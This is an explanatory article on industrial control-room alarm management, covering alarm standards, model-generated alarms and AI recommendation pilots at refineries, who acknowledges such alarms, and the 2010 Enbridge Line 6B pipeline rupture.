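# AI advice and model-generated alarms in industrial control rooms: who acknowledges them and who decides

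## What is an industrial alarm, and what does acknowledging it mean?

An industrial control room is where a small crew runs a refinery, a chemical plant, a pipeline or part of a power system. They rarely touch the equipment. They watch temperatures, pressures, flows and levels on screens, change settings there, and step in when an alarm signals that something has gone wrong. Plants have recently begun to add statistical and machine-learning models that raise their own alarms or recommend actions. Suppliers usually call this output advisory, meaning that a person should decide what to do with it. Whether a person actually decides depends partly on what an alarm requires of the operator and what the control system records when the operator acknowledges it, questions that predate these models.

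### The control room and the console operator

Most large process plants run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that each control one part of the plant. For example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a controller continuously compares the measurement with a target and automatically adjusts a valve to keep the level near the target. Pipelines and power grids, which spread over long distances, use a related system called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A safety instrumented system, which has its own logic, shuts equipment down if a measurement reaches a dangerous value. In *Applying alarm management*, Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019) report that compressors, chillers and furnaces often come with their makers' own controllers, and that engineers have considerable trouble connecting these to the central system.

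The console operator monitors and adjusts one part of the plant through the screens and controls of the human-machine interface (HMI). On a quiet shift, automatic controllers hold the plant steady and the operator mostly supervises, adjusting targets, talking by radio to colleagues outside and watching trends. Nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once, so the control system monitors them and alerts the operator when one becomes abnormal.

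When control rooms used pneumatic instruments and panel boards, each alarm took money and effort to install, so engineers needed a good reason to add one. Slaugenhaupt's *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number* describes how engineers put alarms on everything once computers removed that cost. During a process upset, operators then faced dozens of alarms at a time without knowing which ones mattered. The discipline of alarm management developed to fix this problem.

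### Which standards apply

Two closely related standards set the vocabulary for industrial alarms. ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), comes from the International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineers' body in the United States. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) version. ISA published its first edition in 2009, and IEC adapted it in 2014. ISA then revised its text in 2016, and IEC took over some of those revisions in 2022. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published an older guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999.

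The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 is best treated as current, with a successor in preparation. ISA sells that edition, and in July 2026 the web shop of the American National Standards Institute still marked it as the most recent. ISA announced that work on the next version would start in 2023, and one Norwegian catalogue entry mentions a new edition but gives neither number nor date. The current text of IEC 62682 is the second edition, of December 2022. The committee will leave its contents unchanged until 2027, the stability date given in IEC (2022). The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out in November 2024. It brings the guide's terms into line with the standards, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

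Regulators can lag behind the current standards. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the 2015 British text of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice and the third edition of EEMUA 191 as a related document. In the United States, Slaugenhaupt writes, the workplace safety regulator and the Chemical Safety Board use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark when they evaluate systems and investigate accidents. So the definitions affect a plant even where no law names them.

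### What counts as an alarm

*When is an "alarm" not an alarm*, by the safety consultancy exida, quotes the definition that the two standards share. An alarm is a sound or visible signal that indicates to the operator an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or another abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

The condition that triggers an alarm has to be abnormal. An operator may want to know when an automated sequence finishes a step, but no alarm should sound because nothing is wrong.

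An alarm has to be for the operator. A pressure transmitter can detect that its own electronics are failing and send a warning, and Slaugenhaupt asks who should get it. Maintenance will do the repair, but if the reading is critical, the operator may need to switch to a backup or find another way to judge the pressure until the new transmitter is in. The test is whether the operator can do something to fix or mitigate the situation. The answer can change during the day, since a transmitter that matters a great deal in one phase of a batch may hardly matter in the next. Alford and colleagues point out that operators may be walking the plant or working off site, so an alarm in the central control room may never reach the person who has to act on it.

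The response has to be timely, meaning that some action would help, but only if taken before a certain point. A pump bearing that will need grease within the month is a real problem but does not qualify as an alarm.

A notification that fails one of these tests falls into another category. ISA-18.2 calls it an alert if it concerns an abnormal condition that someone should assess or act on but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. A prompt needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, such as when a batch waits for the operator to enter a laboratory result. A notice, which older documents call a message, needs no timely response. Usage is looser than these definitions, and Alford and colleagues, who all sit on the ISA alarm committee, accept that an alert may not represent an abnormal situation.

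These labels determine how rigorously a notification is managed. The standard sets out at length how a plant must design, document, test and review an alarm, but exida observes that it only defined alerts, without giving requirements or guidance for them. ISA filled part of the gap with a technical report, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), which defines alerts, prompts and notices for operators and other roles. Its guidance does not bind a plant the way a requirement does. ISA noted in its report on advanced alarm methods that model predictions often become alerts because they lack immediate urgency or because the control system cannot treat them as alarms.

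### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose the level in a storage tank rises one percentage point a minute while a pump draws liquid out. The high-level alarm is set at 85%. At 95% the safety system will shut the inlet valve automatically and upset the unit upstream, so the operator wants to act before then. The level takes ten minutes to rise from 85% to 95%, and the valve takes two minutes to close, so the operator has about eight minutes after the alarm to send the command. IEC 62682 calls this the allowable response time. Within it, the operator has to complete three tasks, which IEC names detect, diagnose and respond.

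While the level is at 80%, the alarm is in its normal state.

At 02:10 the pump trips and the level, already high, passes 85%. Most alarms have a short on-delay so that a ripple on the surface does not set them off. When the delay ends, the alarm becomes active and unacknowledged. A horn sounds and a symbol flashes on the screen.

The operator presses a key to silence the horn, but the symbol keeps flashing. Seconds later the operator selects the alarm and acknowledges it, and the symbol turns steady. The alarm is still active, because IEC defines an active alarm as one whose alarm condition is true. Acknowledging it has not lowered the level in the tank, which is still filling.

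The operator responds by opening the trend display, seeing that the outflow has stopped, finding the tripped pump, and closing the inlet valve at 02:14. The level peaks near 90% two minutes later. Someone restarts the pump and the level begins to fall. The alarm returns to normal at 02:30, when the level drops below 83%. That is two points below the 85% limit, a gap engineers call a deadband, which keeps the alarm from switching on and off around the limit.

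If the level had dropped before the operator acknowledged the alarm, the alarm would have entered another state, "returned to normal but unacknowledged", and stayed on the list until someone confirmed having seen it.

Three more states take an alarm out of the operator's sight. Slaugenhaupt sets them out as the forms of suppression in ISA-18.2:

- Shelved. If the level sensor is faulty and the alarm keeps coming back, the operator can hide it for a limited time. IEC has separate provisions for keeping a record of shelved alarms and for reviewing alarms at shift change, since the next operator needs to know what is missing from the screen.
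- Suppressed by design. Engineers program the system to hide an alarm when it would mean nothing, such as a low-level alarm on a tank that the crew has emptied for cleaning.
- Out of service. The plant takes the alarm away while someone repairs or replaces the equipment behind it.

Suppression by design can be intricate. Alford and colleagues describe a hot-water system that normally holds 70°C, with alarms at 65 and 75, and heats itself to 85°C every night to kill bacteria. Without suppression, the high alarm would go off every night. The system therefore hides that alarm while the water heats up, sets new limits of 80 and 95 for the hot period, and hides the high alarm again while the water cools. Other schemes respond to events. When an air compressor fails, every valve that depends on its air may raise an alarm. In Slaugenhaupt's example, the system announces the compressor failure and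 holds back the dozen alarms that follow from it. Somebody has to write these rules in advance, and a wrong rule can hide an alarm that the operator needs.

### Four events, and what the log proves

In the tank example, the operator silenced the alarm, acknowledged it and responded to it, and then the alarm cleared. These four events have different causes and leave different traces.

| Event | What brings it about | What changes | Usual trace |
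|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Operator presses a key | The horn stops | Often none for the individual alarm |
| Acknowledge | Operator selects the alarm and confirms it | The symbol stops flashing | Time and console or user, in the alarm log |
| Respond | Operator acts on the plant, or asks someone to | A valve, pump or setting | A logged command if it went through the control system; a radio call may leave none |
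| Clear | The measurement moves back past the limit | The alarm leaves the active list | Time of return to normal, in the alarm log |

The IEC defines acknowledging as an "operator action that confirms recognition of an alarm". Recognition does not include understanding the cause, agreeing that the alarm is right, or choosing what to do. The log records only a keystroke, which does not prove that the operator recognized the alarm. Many systems let the operator acknowledge a full page of alarms at once, and on some consoles the same key silences the horn.

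The tank alarm was logged as active at 02:10, acknowledged at 02:10 and normal at 02:30. These entries fit the story above, but they would be the same if the operator had pressed the key and turned to something else, and a colleague outside had happened to notice the stopped pump. They would also be the same if the delivery into the tank had ended and the level had fallen without anyone's help. The log can also make a correct and prompt response look slow, for example when an operator closes the valve within a minute but, being busy with it, acknowledges the alarm ten minutes later.

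To tell these nights apart, an investigator has to compare the alarm log with the record of commands and the trend of the level. Most plants keep all three. But the scope of IEC 62682 excludes techniques that analyse alarm data and event data together. A plant can therefore comply fully with the standard and still have no routine way of knowing whether an acknowledgement led to an action.

### Rationalisation

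Long before an alarm sounds, a team, typically of operators and engineers, decides what the operator should do about it. In this process, called alarm rationalisation, the team reviews the proposed alarms one at a time and asks whether each should exist. IEC divides the work into justifying each alarm, setting its limit, giving it a priority, assigning it to a class and removing alarms that fail the review.

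For the tank, the team would write down the likely causes (a tripped pump, a valve left open), the consequence of doing nothing (a shutdown of the inlet and an upset upstream), the response (find the cause, close the inlet) and the time available (eight minutes). The team would then set the priority based on how bad the consequence is and how little time there is. If nobody can name a response, the candidate is not an alarm, and the team either makes it an alert or removes it.

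The resulting record remains useful after the design stage because it is the only place where the plant has stated the correct response to the alarm. Without it, there is no standard for judging whether an operator who acknowledged the alarm and then took no action was negligent or exercised sound judgement. Operators do not always see this record. Alford and colleagues observe that plants often have the guidance from rationalisation but have not built it into the alarm display, and they recommend linking the two.

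Plants can sometimes cut alarm volumes substantially. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes a project at Rompetrol Rafinare that followed the EEMUA guide and used Emerson's software. The article is a supplier's success story, and its figure measures the number of alarms, not how well operators respond to those that remain. Slaugenhaupt objects to treating the count as the goal, because some diagnostic warnings point to the root cause of a later upset and a good review may add them. The aim is to have the right alarms for the present circumstances, which may mean more alarms than the plant has now.

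### How many alarms are too many

Even well-chosen alarms can arrive faster than one person can deal with them. Common industry benchmarks are averages for one operator's console, usually over at least a month. About one alarm every ten minutes (roughly 150 a day) is very likely to be acceptable, and about two (300 a day) is the most that one operator can manage.

An average alarm rate can hide short bursts. A console with 130 alarms in a day is within the benchmark, even if 100 of them came in the twenty minutes after a compressor failed. Engineers therefore count alarm floods separately. A flood is usually defined as beginning when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ending when the count drops below five in ten minutes. The common target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute to detect each alarm, diagnose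 it and respond, whereas the tank operator needed four minutes for a single alarm with a simple cause.

IEC also has plants track alarms that chatter on and off, alarms that clear before anyone can act, stale alarms that stay active for long periods, the few alarms that produce most of the load, and unauthorised suppression. Each problem has its own remedy, such as a wider deadband for an alarm that chatters.

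None of these thresholds marks a sharp limit of human ability. Slaugenhaupt thinks the number of alarms an operator can handle depends on how urgent, important and complex the responses are, and on the operator's skill and experience. Two contradictory alarms in ten minutes may be harder to handle than six with obvious remedies, though neither set is large enough to count as a flood.

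## How does a model produce an alarm or a recommendation?

The tank's high-level alarm compares one measurement with one fixed limit. For a model alarm, software first calculates what a measurement should be, what it will be in ten minutes, or how unusual hundreds of measurements look together, then compares the result with a threshold that somebody chose. Other models run after an alarm has sounded and recommend how to respond.

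### Measured minus predicted

Take the pump that draws liquid out of the tank. Its maker publishes a curve giving the discharge pressure at any flow and speed, so a model can calculate what the pressure should be right now. The gap between measurement and prediction is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the measured value at time t and ŷ(t) is the predicted value. If the model predicts 8.0 bar and the gauge reads 7.5 bar, the residual is −0.5 bar. Something is wrong, but the ordinary low-pressure alarm does not sound because its limit is 6 bar. The impeller may have worn, or the gauge or the flow meter may be inaccurate, and the engineer cannot determine which from the residual alone.

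In practice, a residual is never zero, because models are imperfect and measurements are noisy (*A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning*, 2012). Engineers therefore choose a threshold γ, and the software raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds it. When there are several residuals, the software often adds up their squares and compares the sum with the threshold. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) uses this rule.

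Suppose the healthy pump's residual scatters around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 bar. A threshold of two standard deviations then gives false alarms on 4.6% of checks, and one of three standard deviations on 0.3%, according to *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026). The share of faults that the threshold catches depends on how large they are. If a fault shifts the average residual by μ, the two probabilities for a single check are:

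false alarm = 2Q(γ/σ)

detection = Q((γ − μ)/σ) + Q((γ + μ)/σ)

Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The formulas come from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper about a very different industry, but the statistics are the same. For a worn pump with a shift of 0.5 bar and one check a minute, they give:

| Threshold | False alarms while the pump is healthy | Chance that one check catches the fault | Chance that ten checks in a row miss it |
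|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 bar (2σ) | About 66 a day | 69% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.6 bar (3σ) | About 4 a day | 31% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 bar (4σ) | One every 11 days | 7% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 bar nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the fault then has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for ten minutes. Such a delay hardly matters for a slowly wearing pump, but it is serious when a fault leaves the operator eight minutes to act.

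An on-delay, like the one on the tank's alarm, eases the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. If the software alarms only after three checks in a row above 0.4 bar, the healthy pump produces about one false alarm a week, and the worn pump sets off the alarm after six or seven minutes on average, compared with fifteen for the 0.8 bar threshold. These figures assume that each minute's noise is independent of the last. Real noise often persists from one minute to the next, so three high readings in a row are more common than calculated and false alarms come in clusters.

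False alarms also increase with the size of the plant. Two thousand detectors like this one, each with a threshold of three standard deviations, would produce almost 7,800 false alarms a day, while one operator can manage about 300 alarms of any kind a day. The orbital paper considers an extreme case of 100,000 channels checked every second. To limit purely statistical false alerts to one every ten days, each threshold would have to be about 6.8 standard deviations, which could make slowly developing faults hard to detect. The paper proposes keeping hard limits for immediate safety, adding persistence and rate-of-change checks for components, and using combined residuals for diagnosis.

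### One score for many sensors

A learned anomaly score replaces those thousands of separate tests with one. It can also detect faults that no single sensor shows. For example, if two temperatures have risen and fallen together for years and now move apart, the combination is abnormal even if each temperature is within its normal range.

A common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that engineers train on data from normal operation to compress a set of readings and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), the network reconstructs a sliding window of recent readings from all the sensors. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the actual and reconstructed readings, taken over every sensor and time step in the window. The alarm threshold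 is the mean score on healthy training data plus a multiple λ of the standard deviation, for example 2.5. Raising λ reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. The operator typically sees a trend of the score and a list of the sensors that contributed most to it, and has to work out the cause from there.

A plant's normal readings change when it switches products. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore trains a model for each operating mode and sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of that mode's normal errors, so about one normal reading in twenty triggers a flag. At one reading a minute with no further filtering, this would produce about 72 false alarms a day.

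Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, starts from the number of false alarms that a control room could handle. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 29 false alarms daily and a rate of 0.1% about three. Blakely tested eleven detectors at fixed false-positive rates like these on a simulated chemical process and on a real sodium test loop. Detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the test loop, where neural networks did worst. Both processes ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

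Most published detectors have been tested under easier conditions than those in a working plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), named after the simulator that most of this research relies on, argues that simulators lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants. Companies usually keep their process data private, but *NoBOOM* offers a public collection that includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. A test on real data is still easier than plant use if researchers choose the threshold afterwards. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026) does this for each model it evaluates, picking the threshold that works best on 46 real production runs, 22 of them anomalous. The paper presents the results as the best achievable, not as what a plant would get. Faults are also far rarer in daily operation than in those 46 runs,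 so a smaller share of alarms would be true.

### Forecasting that a limit will be crossed

The simplest forecast extends a trend. If a tank is 75% full and its level is rising one percentage point a minute, it will reach its 85% alarm limit in ten minutes, and the software can notify the operator now. A learned forecast works similarly but uses more inputs. It takes recent measurements, calculates features such as the rate of change, estimates the future value or the chance of crossing the limit, and raises an alert if it predicts a crossing within a set horizon. A longer horizon gives the operator more time to respond, but more can happen in the meantime to make the forecast wrong.

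TotalEnergies has tried this at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, with Honeywell, which makes the refinery's control system. The pilot began in October 2024 on the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. Steam drives the unit's compressor. When power fluctuations disturb the boilers, the steam pressure dips and the compressor can trip, which makes the plant shut down and flare gas. Operators can prevent this by cutting steam to less important equipment, but they used to have too little time to decide what to cut.

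Honeywell (2025) announced in November that its Experion Operations Assistant had forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, and called the results preliminary. In *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Control, a TotalEnergies engineer said the five events were pressure dips and that the target was 10 to 15 minutes of warning. The company hoped to extend the warning to between 15 and 25 minutes and to add outside information such as the weather.

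The next account came in June 2026, from Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery. Control's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports Klein's results for three forecasting models:

- For steam disturbances, the first version had reasonable accuracy but gave little warning. Engineers then added features for the pressure's volatility, rate of change, acceleration and distance from the threshold. The model now predicts dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators have acted on at least two of its alerts.
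- For the coke drums, which fill and empty in turn, a model predicted the level with 75% accuracy. TotalEnergies did not keep it, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions that the model does not cover.
- For spalling, the periodic removal of coke from the heater tubes, a model reached about 75% accuracy with updates every two hours over a cycle of roughly a month. In November the team had tested it on only one spalling event.

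These figures are hard to interpret. Klein said of the steam model that "accuracy also increased by 85%", which could mean that accuracy rose to 85%, or that it rose by 85% from an unstated starting point. The reported warning times also differ. The average was 12 minutes for the five events, while Honeywell (2026) reported an average of 5 to 10 minutes in its pilot phase, which also included Chevron. Klein cited an average gain of about 18 minutes, apparently over an earlier version of the model.

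Even a clear accuracy figure would be of little use for judging forecasts of a rare event. Suppose a model had made a forecast every hour for the six months up to November 2025, and the five dips were the only ones. A program that never issued a warning would have been right in more than 99.8% of those hours. To judge the steam model, an outsider would need to know how many alerts it issued, how many were not followed by a dip, and how many dips came without an alert. None of the published accounts gives these counts. They also don't compare the results with similar months before the pilot, or with operators who did not have the forecasts, so there is no way to tell how many shutdowns the model prevented.

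Forecasts are harder to score when operators act on them. If an operator cuts off steam after an alert about a pressure drop and the pressure holds, either the forecast was right and the action worked, or the pressure was never going to drop. A plant can partly solve this problem by running the model for a few months without showing operators its alerts, then comparing its forecasts with what happened.

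All the Port Arthur results come from Honeywell or from its customer's staff speaking at Honeywell's conferences, and Control's *Honeywell Users Group* page labels the June 2026 coverage as sponsored. However, TotalEnergies also said it had dropped the drum model, which a purely promotional account might have left out. The evidence supports the conclusion that the steam model gave useful warning on several occasions, but it doesn't show how often the model gave false alarms.

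### Recommending a response

A guidance system typically starts from an alarm that has already sounded. For the tank's high-level alarm, the software would search for earlier occurrences, the operators' actions after each one, and the relevant procedures and drawings. It would then retrieve a stored response or have a language model write one, and a panel beside the alarm would display the instruction to check the outlet pump and close the inlet valve.

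In 2024, Honeywell and Chevron began building a system that would mine historical data for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that brought the process back to normal (Honeywell, 2024). Chevron had five to ten years of records, and its engineers first tried machine learning alone. In Control's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, Amit Jain, a senior process control engineer at the company, says that they "got a lot of hallucinations". Here the word refers to errors in the software's analysis of the historical data, rather than its usual meaning of a language model making things up.

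Jain explains that an operator who acts after an alarm may be responding to something else. For example, a column's temperature alarm may sound while the operator is dealing with a failing pump in another unit. If the operator cuts the feed to protect the pump and the temperature happens to fall, the records will show the alarm, then the feed cut, then the return to normal. If this happens several times, the software will recommend cutting the feed for a temperature alarm, which could be useless or harmful. More data of the same sort won't fix this, because timestamps don't show why the operator acted.

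Chevron and Honeywell supplied the missing context with a knowledge graph, a map of how parts of the facility are related. It covers the equipment and its physical connections, the control system, and the safety procedures, including which alarms can lead to which shutdowns. With the graph, the software can check whether the feed valve is connected to the column that raised the alarm. If it isn't, the feed cut was probably a response to another problem. The graph narrows the possible explanations but doesn't prove any of them, because two units can share a feed line and an operator can have two reasons for one action. Jain called building the graph one of the biggest challenges.

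Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues that retrieving documents works less well when recovery depends on scattered relations among equipment, faults, interlocks and operating modes. For example, a pump manual and a drawing of the valve may not show how closing the valve will affect the unit upstream. *OperAItor* (2026), in which language-model agents operate a simulated chemical plant, warns against treating each alarm as a separate control problem, because the right action depends on the condition causing the alarms.

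Chevron has a person review the recommended action for each alarm situation before the software's findings reach operators. Jain compares this process to alarm rationalisation. Only approved guidance appears on the console, within the operator's usual screens. The Port Arthur refinery has a similar system on more than 300 coker tags (individual measurement or control points). The refinery's experts approved the system's guidance, and Klein found it most valuable for new operators. As of June 2026, the system was still under extended evaluation.

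This review can catch a recommendation to cut feed that makes no sense for a temperature alarm. But the reviewer approves a response to a type of situation, possibly months before the alarm sounds, and cannot know whether the spare pump will be out for repair at the time. The operator on shift still has to judge whether the approved advice fits the current conditions. Neither company has published how many recommendations its reviewers rejected, how often operators followed the rest, or how often the advice turned out to be wrong.

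An alternative is to check each recommendation when the software makes it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which a language model proposes recovery actions and an external validator tests each one before it is carried out. The validator is either a set of formal rules or a simulation of the plant. This check can account for the plant's current state, but only as far as the rules or simulation represent it.

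### Agents in the control room

In 2026, suppliers began to combine these functions in what they call agents. These programs run continuously in the background, draw on several models and data sources, and carry out multi-step tasks.

ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched four such agents in September. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a reprinted press release, describes a Detect agent that looks for departures from normal across thousands of variables, much like the anomaly score above. An Advise agent uses chemical engineering knowledge, plant documents and procedures to suggest a fix. A Log agent records operators' spoken or typed observations, and a Handover agent drafts the summary for the next shift. The company says its system is live at more than 30 plants and reduces false positives, but it gives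 no false-alarm rate. It also says every alert, operator interaction and resolution improves the agents. If so, the agents are learning from the same kind of record that led to errors in Chevron's first models, and the result depends on how well the system can identify why an operator acted.

In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, to be released in the autumn. The Alarm Insight Agent summarises and ranks alarms during an alarm flood, and the Root Cause Agent links alarms, trips and equipment conditions to find what started a problem. The other three help with stalled start-up sequences, predict equipment failures and look for badly tuned control loops. According to Emerson, the agents act only with human approval. Its evidence is two anecdotes, one of them about an agent that took seconds to find a failed start-up condition that would previously have taken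 hours to find. An agent that ranks alarms can also place the one that matters far down the list, which a simple detector cannot do, and Emerson has published no figures on how often this happens.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition, which the company planned to release before the end of 2026, uses three agents to handle abnormal situations. Control's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes one that looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still within their limits, one that uses machine learning to find unusual behaviour across the process, and one that follows fixed rules. A small language model turns written procedures into automated work instructions, or questions engineers where no procedure exists. This work is done in advance, and experts verify each situation before operators can use it, because Honeywell does not want a language model improvising during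 an upset.

The platform can also act on its own, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Controllers and alarms that use that reading will then respond to the model's estimate. Honeywell markets the platform as a step towards autonomous control rooms, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi.

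## Who acknowledges a model alarm?

A plant that installs one of these models must decide whose screen shows its output. The tank's high-level alarm obviously belongs on the console, where the person who can close the valve sits. A model alarm may need two people, one who understands the model and one who controls the equipment, and they may work in different departments or cities.

### What the label decides

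Who acknowledges a model's output depends largely on whether the plant classes it as an alarm or an alert. An alarm goes to the operator's console with a rationalised response, and someone has to acknowledge it there. The plant may email an alert to an engineer to read later, and nobody has to acknowledge it.

The *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents in the United States, describes the control system that the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge used in 2010. Notifications at severity levels 4 to 8 made a sound, had their own colours and stayed on a panel until the operator acknowledged them. Those at levels 2 and 3 were silent and bypassed the panel, going straight into the historical record, where an operator would find them only by looking.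 Moving a model's output from level 4 to level 3 would have silenced it and kept it off the panel without any change to the model.

ISA noted two reasons why model predictions become alerts rather than alarms, which are lack of urgency and the limits of the control system. Only the first is sound, because the control system's limits have nothing to do with the hazard. A forecast that needs a response within ten minutes meets the definition of an alarm wherever the software runs.

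### Six possible recipients

Arrangements differ between plants, but these are typical:

| Recipient | What they can see | What they may do | Time to act | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | The live process and all its alarms, but little of the model's workings | Change the process or shut it down | Minutes | Time and console or user in the alarm log, plus any commands |
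| Shift supervisor | Several consoles, staffing, work in progress | Direct the operator, call people in, approve a restart | Minutes | A logbook entry or a recorded call, if anything |
| Specialist analyst | The model's inputs, residuals and diagnostics | Judge whether the model is working, and advise | Minutes, if the operator is waiting | A ticket or a call, often nothing in the alarm log |
| Reliability engineer | Long trends, vibration data, repair history | Request an inspection or repair | Days or weeks | A work order in the maintenance system |
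| Remote monitoring centre | Data copied from many sites, sometimes with a delay | Phone or message the plant | Minutes to days, depending on the contract | A case in the centre's own software |
| Software | Only the data its rules use | Change the alarm's status or forward it | Seconds | A system account, or an entry that looks like a person's |

The operator and the supervisor control the plant but usually can't see why the model raised the alarm. They have to rely on the judgement of the analyst and the engineers, who can see why but can't operate the plant themselves. The operator or supervisor usually gets that judgement by phone, and the alarm log doesn't record the call.

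Even an operator's own entry may not identify the operator. According to *Control Room Management Roles and Responsibilities*, a set of slides from the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, some pipeline companies don't have their console operators sign on and off the control system, and the rules don't require it. Without a personal sign-on, an acknowledgement identifies only a console and a time, and an investigator has to work out from the shift roster who was sitting there.

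### The Enbridge Line 6B rupture

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and was controlled from Edmonton, Alberta. The pipe broke near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. A leak-detection model raised an alarm within about five minutes, but control centre staff did not learn of the break for more than 17 hours. The NTSB's final report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), sets out who judged each alarm and why they got it wrong.

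Enbridge's Material Balance System was a physical model that compared measured values with predicted ones. It calculated the expected flow and pressure from the line's dimensions, valves and elevations and from live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density. A flow meter at the Marshall pump station divided the line into two sections, and the software kept a volume balance for each. According to the NTSB's factual report, an alarm sounded when about 50 cubic metres was unaccounted for over 5 minutes, 100 over 20 minutes, or 300 over two hours. These thresholds equal 10, 5 and 2.5 cubic metres a minute, so the 5-minute alarm indicated the highest leak rate.

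The model worked only if the pipe was full of liquid. When the pressure drops far enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, which pipeline staff call column separation. This usually happens at high points, and often when a line starts or stops. Everyone in the control centre knew that it made the model unreliable. But a rupture also empties the pipe and produces the same indications, so a diagnosis of column separation could not rule out a leak. The analysts were also dismissing the model's alarm using a vapour reading that the same model had calculated, even though they considered the model unreliable.

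Each shift at Enbridge had 22 operators, two shift leads and one analyst for the leak-detection model. An operator could stop a line at any time but had no training in the model's displays. When a leak alarm came in, the operator told a shift lead, who nearly always passed it to the analyst. Enbridge had created the analyst's job in its information technology department in 2008 to determine whether the software was working.

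Under their procedures, control-room staff and analysts each left the verdict on an alarm to the other. Control-room staff expected the analyst to call it "valid" or "false". If the analyst called it valid, a restart needed permission from the on-call supervisor or regional management; otherwise the line could run without further approval. The analysts' flowchart used neither word. If the model showed vapour, analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable and that starting the line was the operator's decision.

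**The first alarm.** The day operator began a planned shutdown of the line at 5:55 p.m. The pipe ruptured at 5:58, about 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall station. The station shut down automatically, and alarms for an invalid pressure, a low suction pressure and the station shutdown appeared almost immediately. The operator acknowledged them, and they left the panel. By 6:03 the 5-minute leak alarm had sounded, and the operator reported it to a shift lead, who contacted the analyst. At 6:05 the analyst called the operator and attributed the leak alarm to column separation. The alarm cleared a few minutes later, as these alarms did whenever the flow stopped.

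Enbridge's procedures listed a sudden pressure drop, a station shutting itself down as pressure fell, and an active leak alarm as "leak triggers". Three triggers called for an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications. All three were present by 6:03. The line was already stopping for other reasons, but nobody sent the notifications. The line then stood idle for ten hours, as scheduled, with zero pressure at Marshall.

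The night shift arrived for the handover at about 8 p.m. Enbridge required the outgoing staff to pass on certain information but did not require them to write it down. The night operator told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms. The day operator said that he had mentioned them, according to the NTSB's factual report, but there is no written record to settle the disagreement.

The night operator restarted the line for the first time at 4:04 a.m., and the 5-minute leak alarm returned by 4:12. The analyst on duty again blamed column separation, then noticed that the model was using the wrong settings because the software did not reflect valves that staff had closed at another station for a pipe inspection. By 4:24 a 20-minute alarm had also sounded, and the pressure downstream of Marshall was below 1 pound per square inch (psi).

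An Enbridge rule required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve a column separation in ten minutes. The company had adopted the limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in the same control centre had also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. This time a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to continue. A colleague found a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a drained pipe, and a shift lead used it. The operator told the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained or else was leaking.

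By 5:00 the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. At that rate, the shortfall over five minutes was roughly twice the alarm threshold. The model correctly showed that oil was missing, but it could not distinguish oil filling a gap in the pipe from oil running into a creek. The operator stopped the line at 5:03.

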